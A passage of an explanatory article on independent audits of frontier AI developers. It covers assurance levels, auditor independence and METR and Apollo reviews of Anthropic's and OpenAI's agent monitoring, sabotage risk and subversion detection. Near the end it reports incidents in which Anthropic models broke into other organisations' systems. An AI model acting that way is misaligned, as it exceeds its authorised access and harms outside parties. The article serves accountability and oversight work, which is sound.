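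| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware and unannounced inspections | The developer kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, by which they mean systems no more than about a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. This group could be defined, for example, as companies that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best.

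The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is the important one for controls. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly accepts the company's account of its own practices, so the audit may contain no evidence that a safeguard stayed on. At AAL-2 the auditor reads release checklists and records of decisions, repeats some of the company's tests, and checks that the model under examination is the one customers use. This could produce level 4 evidence for the controls in the sample. Even the smallest company that counts as a large developer under the state laws could probably afford an AAL-2 audit.

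METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2. AAL-3 would require full access to every model, which is hard to reconcile with keeping the architecture off limits. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even AAL-3 would not satisfy someone who believed the company would take any chance to deceive its auditors.

At AAL-3, they would also require someone other than the developer to pay for the audit, because an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still hope for another contract next year. They call for progress on alternatives to developer payment by the end of 2026. In the meantime, they want auditors to avoid relying on one client for much of their income, keep consulting separate and observe a waiting period before moving between an audit firm and a developer. A body modelled on the PCAOB would check the auditors' work. The research on listed companies that bought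 other services from their auditors gives these rules some support.

The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, organisations that might carry out the audits the paper argues for.

### Who counts as an independent assessor

The White House accord lets a company choose an external auditor or an evaluator. Desai objects that it does not define who is qualified to do the work or what independence requires, and that it has no rule for conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a developer's controls could therefore also assess them. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of business ties and an independent check on the quality of each assessor's work.

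Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and certified Anthropic under ISO 42001. Rules that favoured accreditation would probably bring her firm business and could shut out small non-profits. Her criticism is still sound, and anyone can check it against what the companies have done. Anthropic has appointed both METR, which takes no fee, and Accenture, a paid business partner, and the accord does not distinguish between them. Desai also accepts that assurance firms are not automatically qualified to judge how a model behaves.

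Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. Its own criteria for evaluators include expertise in frontier models and owning no shares in the company they evaluate. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

OpenAI has also published seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that they include time for the company to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a working jailbreak, which attackers could copy. But the report should record the original failure, as an auditor records a deviation that the company has since corrected. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

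As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol in a state registry. SB 813, introduced in California the same year, would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. A registry would help a customer find out who an auditor is, but enrolment would not show that the auditor can test a classifier.

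### What outsiders have examined so far

In March 2026, METR (2026) reported on an outside test of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. The test found several new weaknesses, some since fixed, but none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report. The test is stronger evidence than the company's own description of its monitoring, but reaching level 4 for a whole period would also require records showing that the monitoring ran throughout.

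METR's other recent work has mostly assessed risks and arguments. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers provided their most capable internal models and described how they monitored AI use inside the company. They also approved which confidential facts METR could disclose. Readers can learn how developers say they monitor their agents, which is weaker evidence than a sample of alerts would be.

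Two reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report show how much the terms of a review can vary, even with the same evaluator and developer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, so an auditor would call it a review of a document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

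METR's evaluators also had extensive internal data for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. The greater access let METR check the company's reasoning against other evidence, but METR didn't test whether any safeguard had operated.

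Readers can't fully check that work either. Anthropic heavily redacted a companion report on how quickly AI is speeding up its research. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that this made METR's findings harder to verify. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown competitors how to move faster. The risk of helping competitors is a serious concern for a report about research methods.

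The work under way at OpenAI is closer to a test of controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Six people from Apollo will spend four months assessing four claims, including that OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning if the model tried to subvert its developer. Apollo plans to publish its methods and list the questions it couldn't assess.

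METR is also investigating the hacking incidents at Anthropic, separately from its work on the pace of research. It proposes to conduct such inquiries by reading transcripts, interviewing staff and studying how training might have encouraged the behaviour. That should help explain why the models broke into other organisations' systems. To find out whether anyone had checked the test environments beforehand, METR would also need the network logs and any records of earlier tests.
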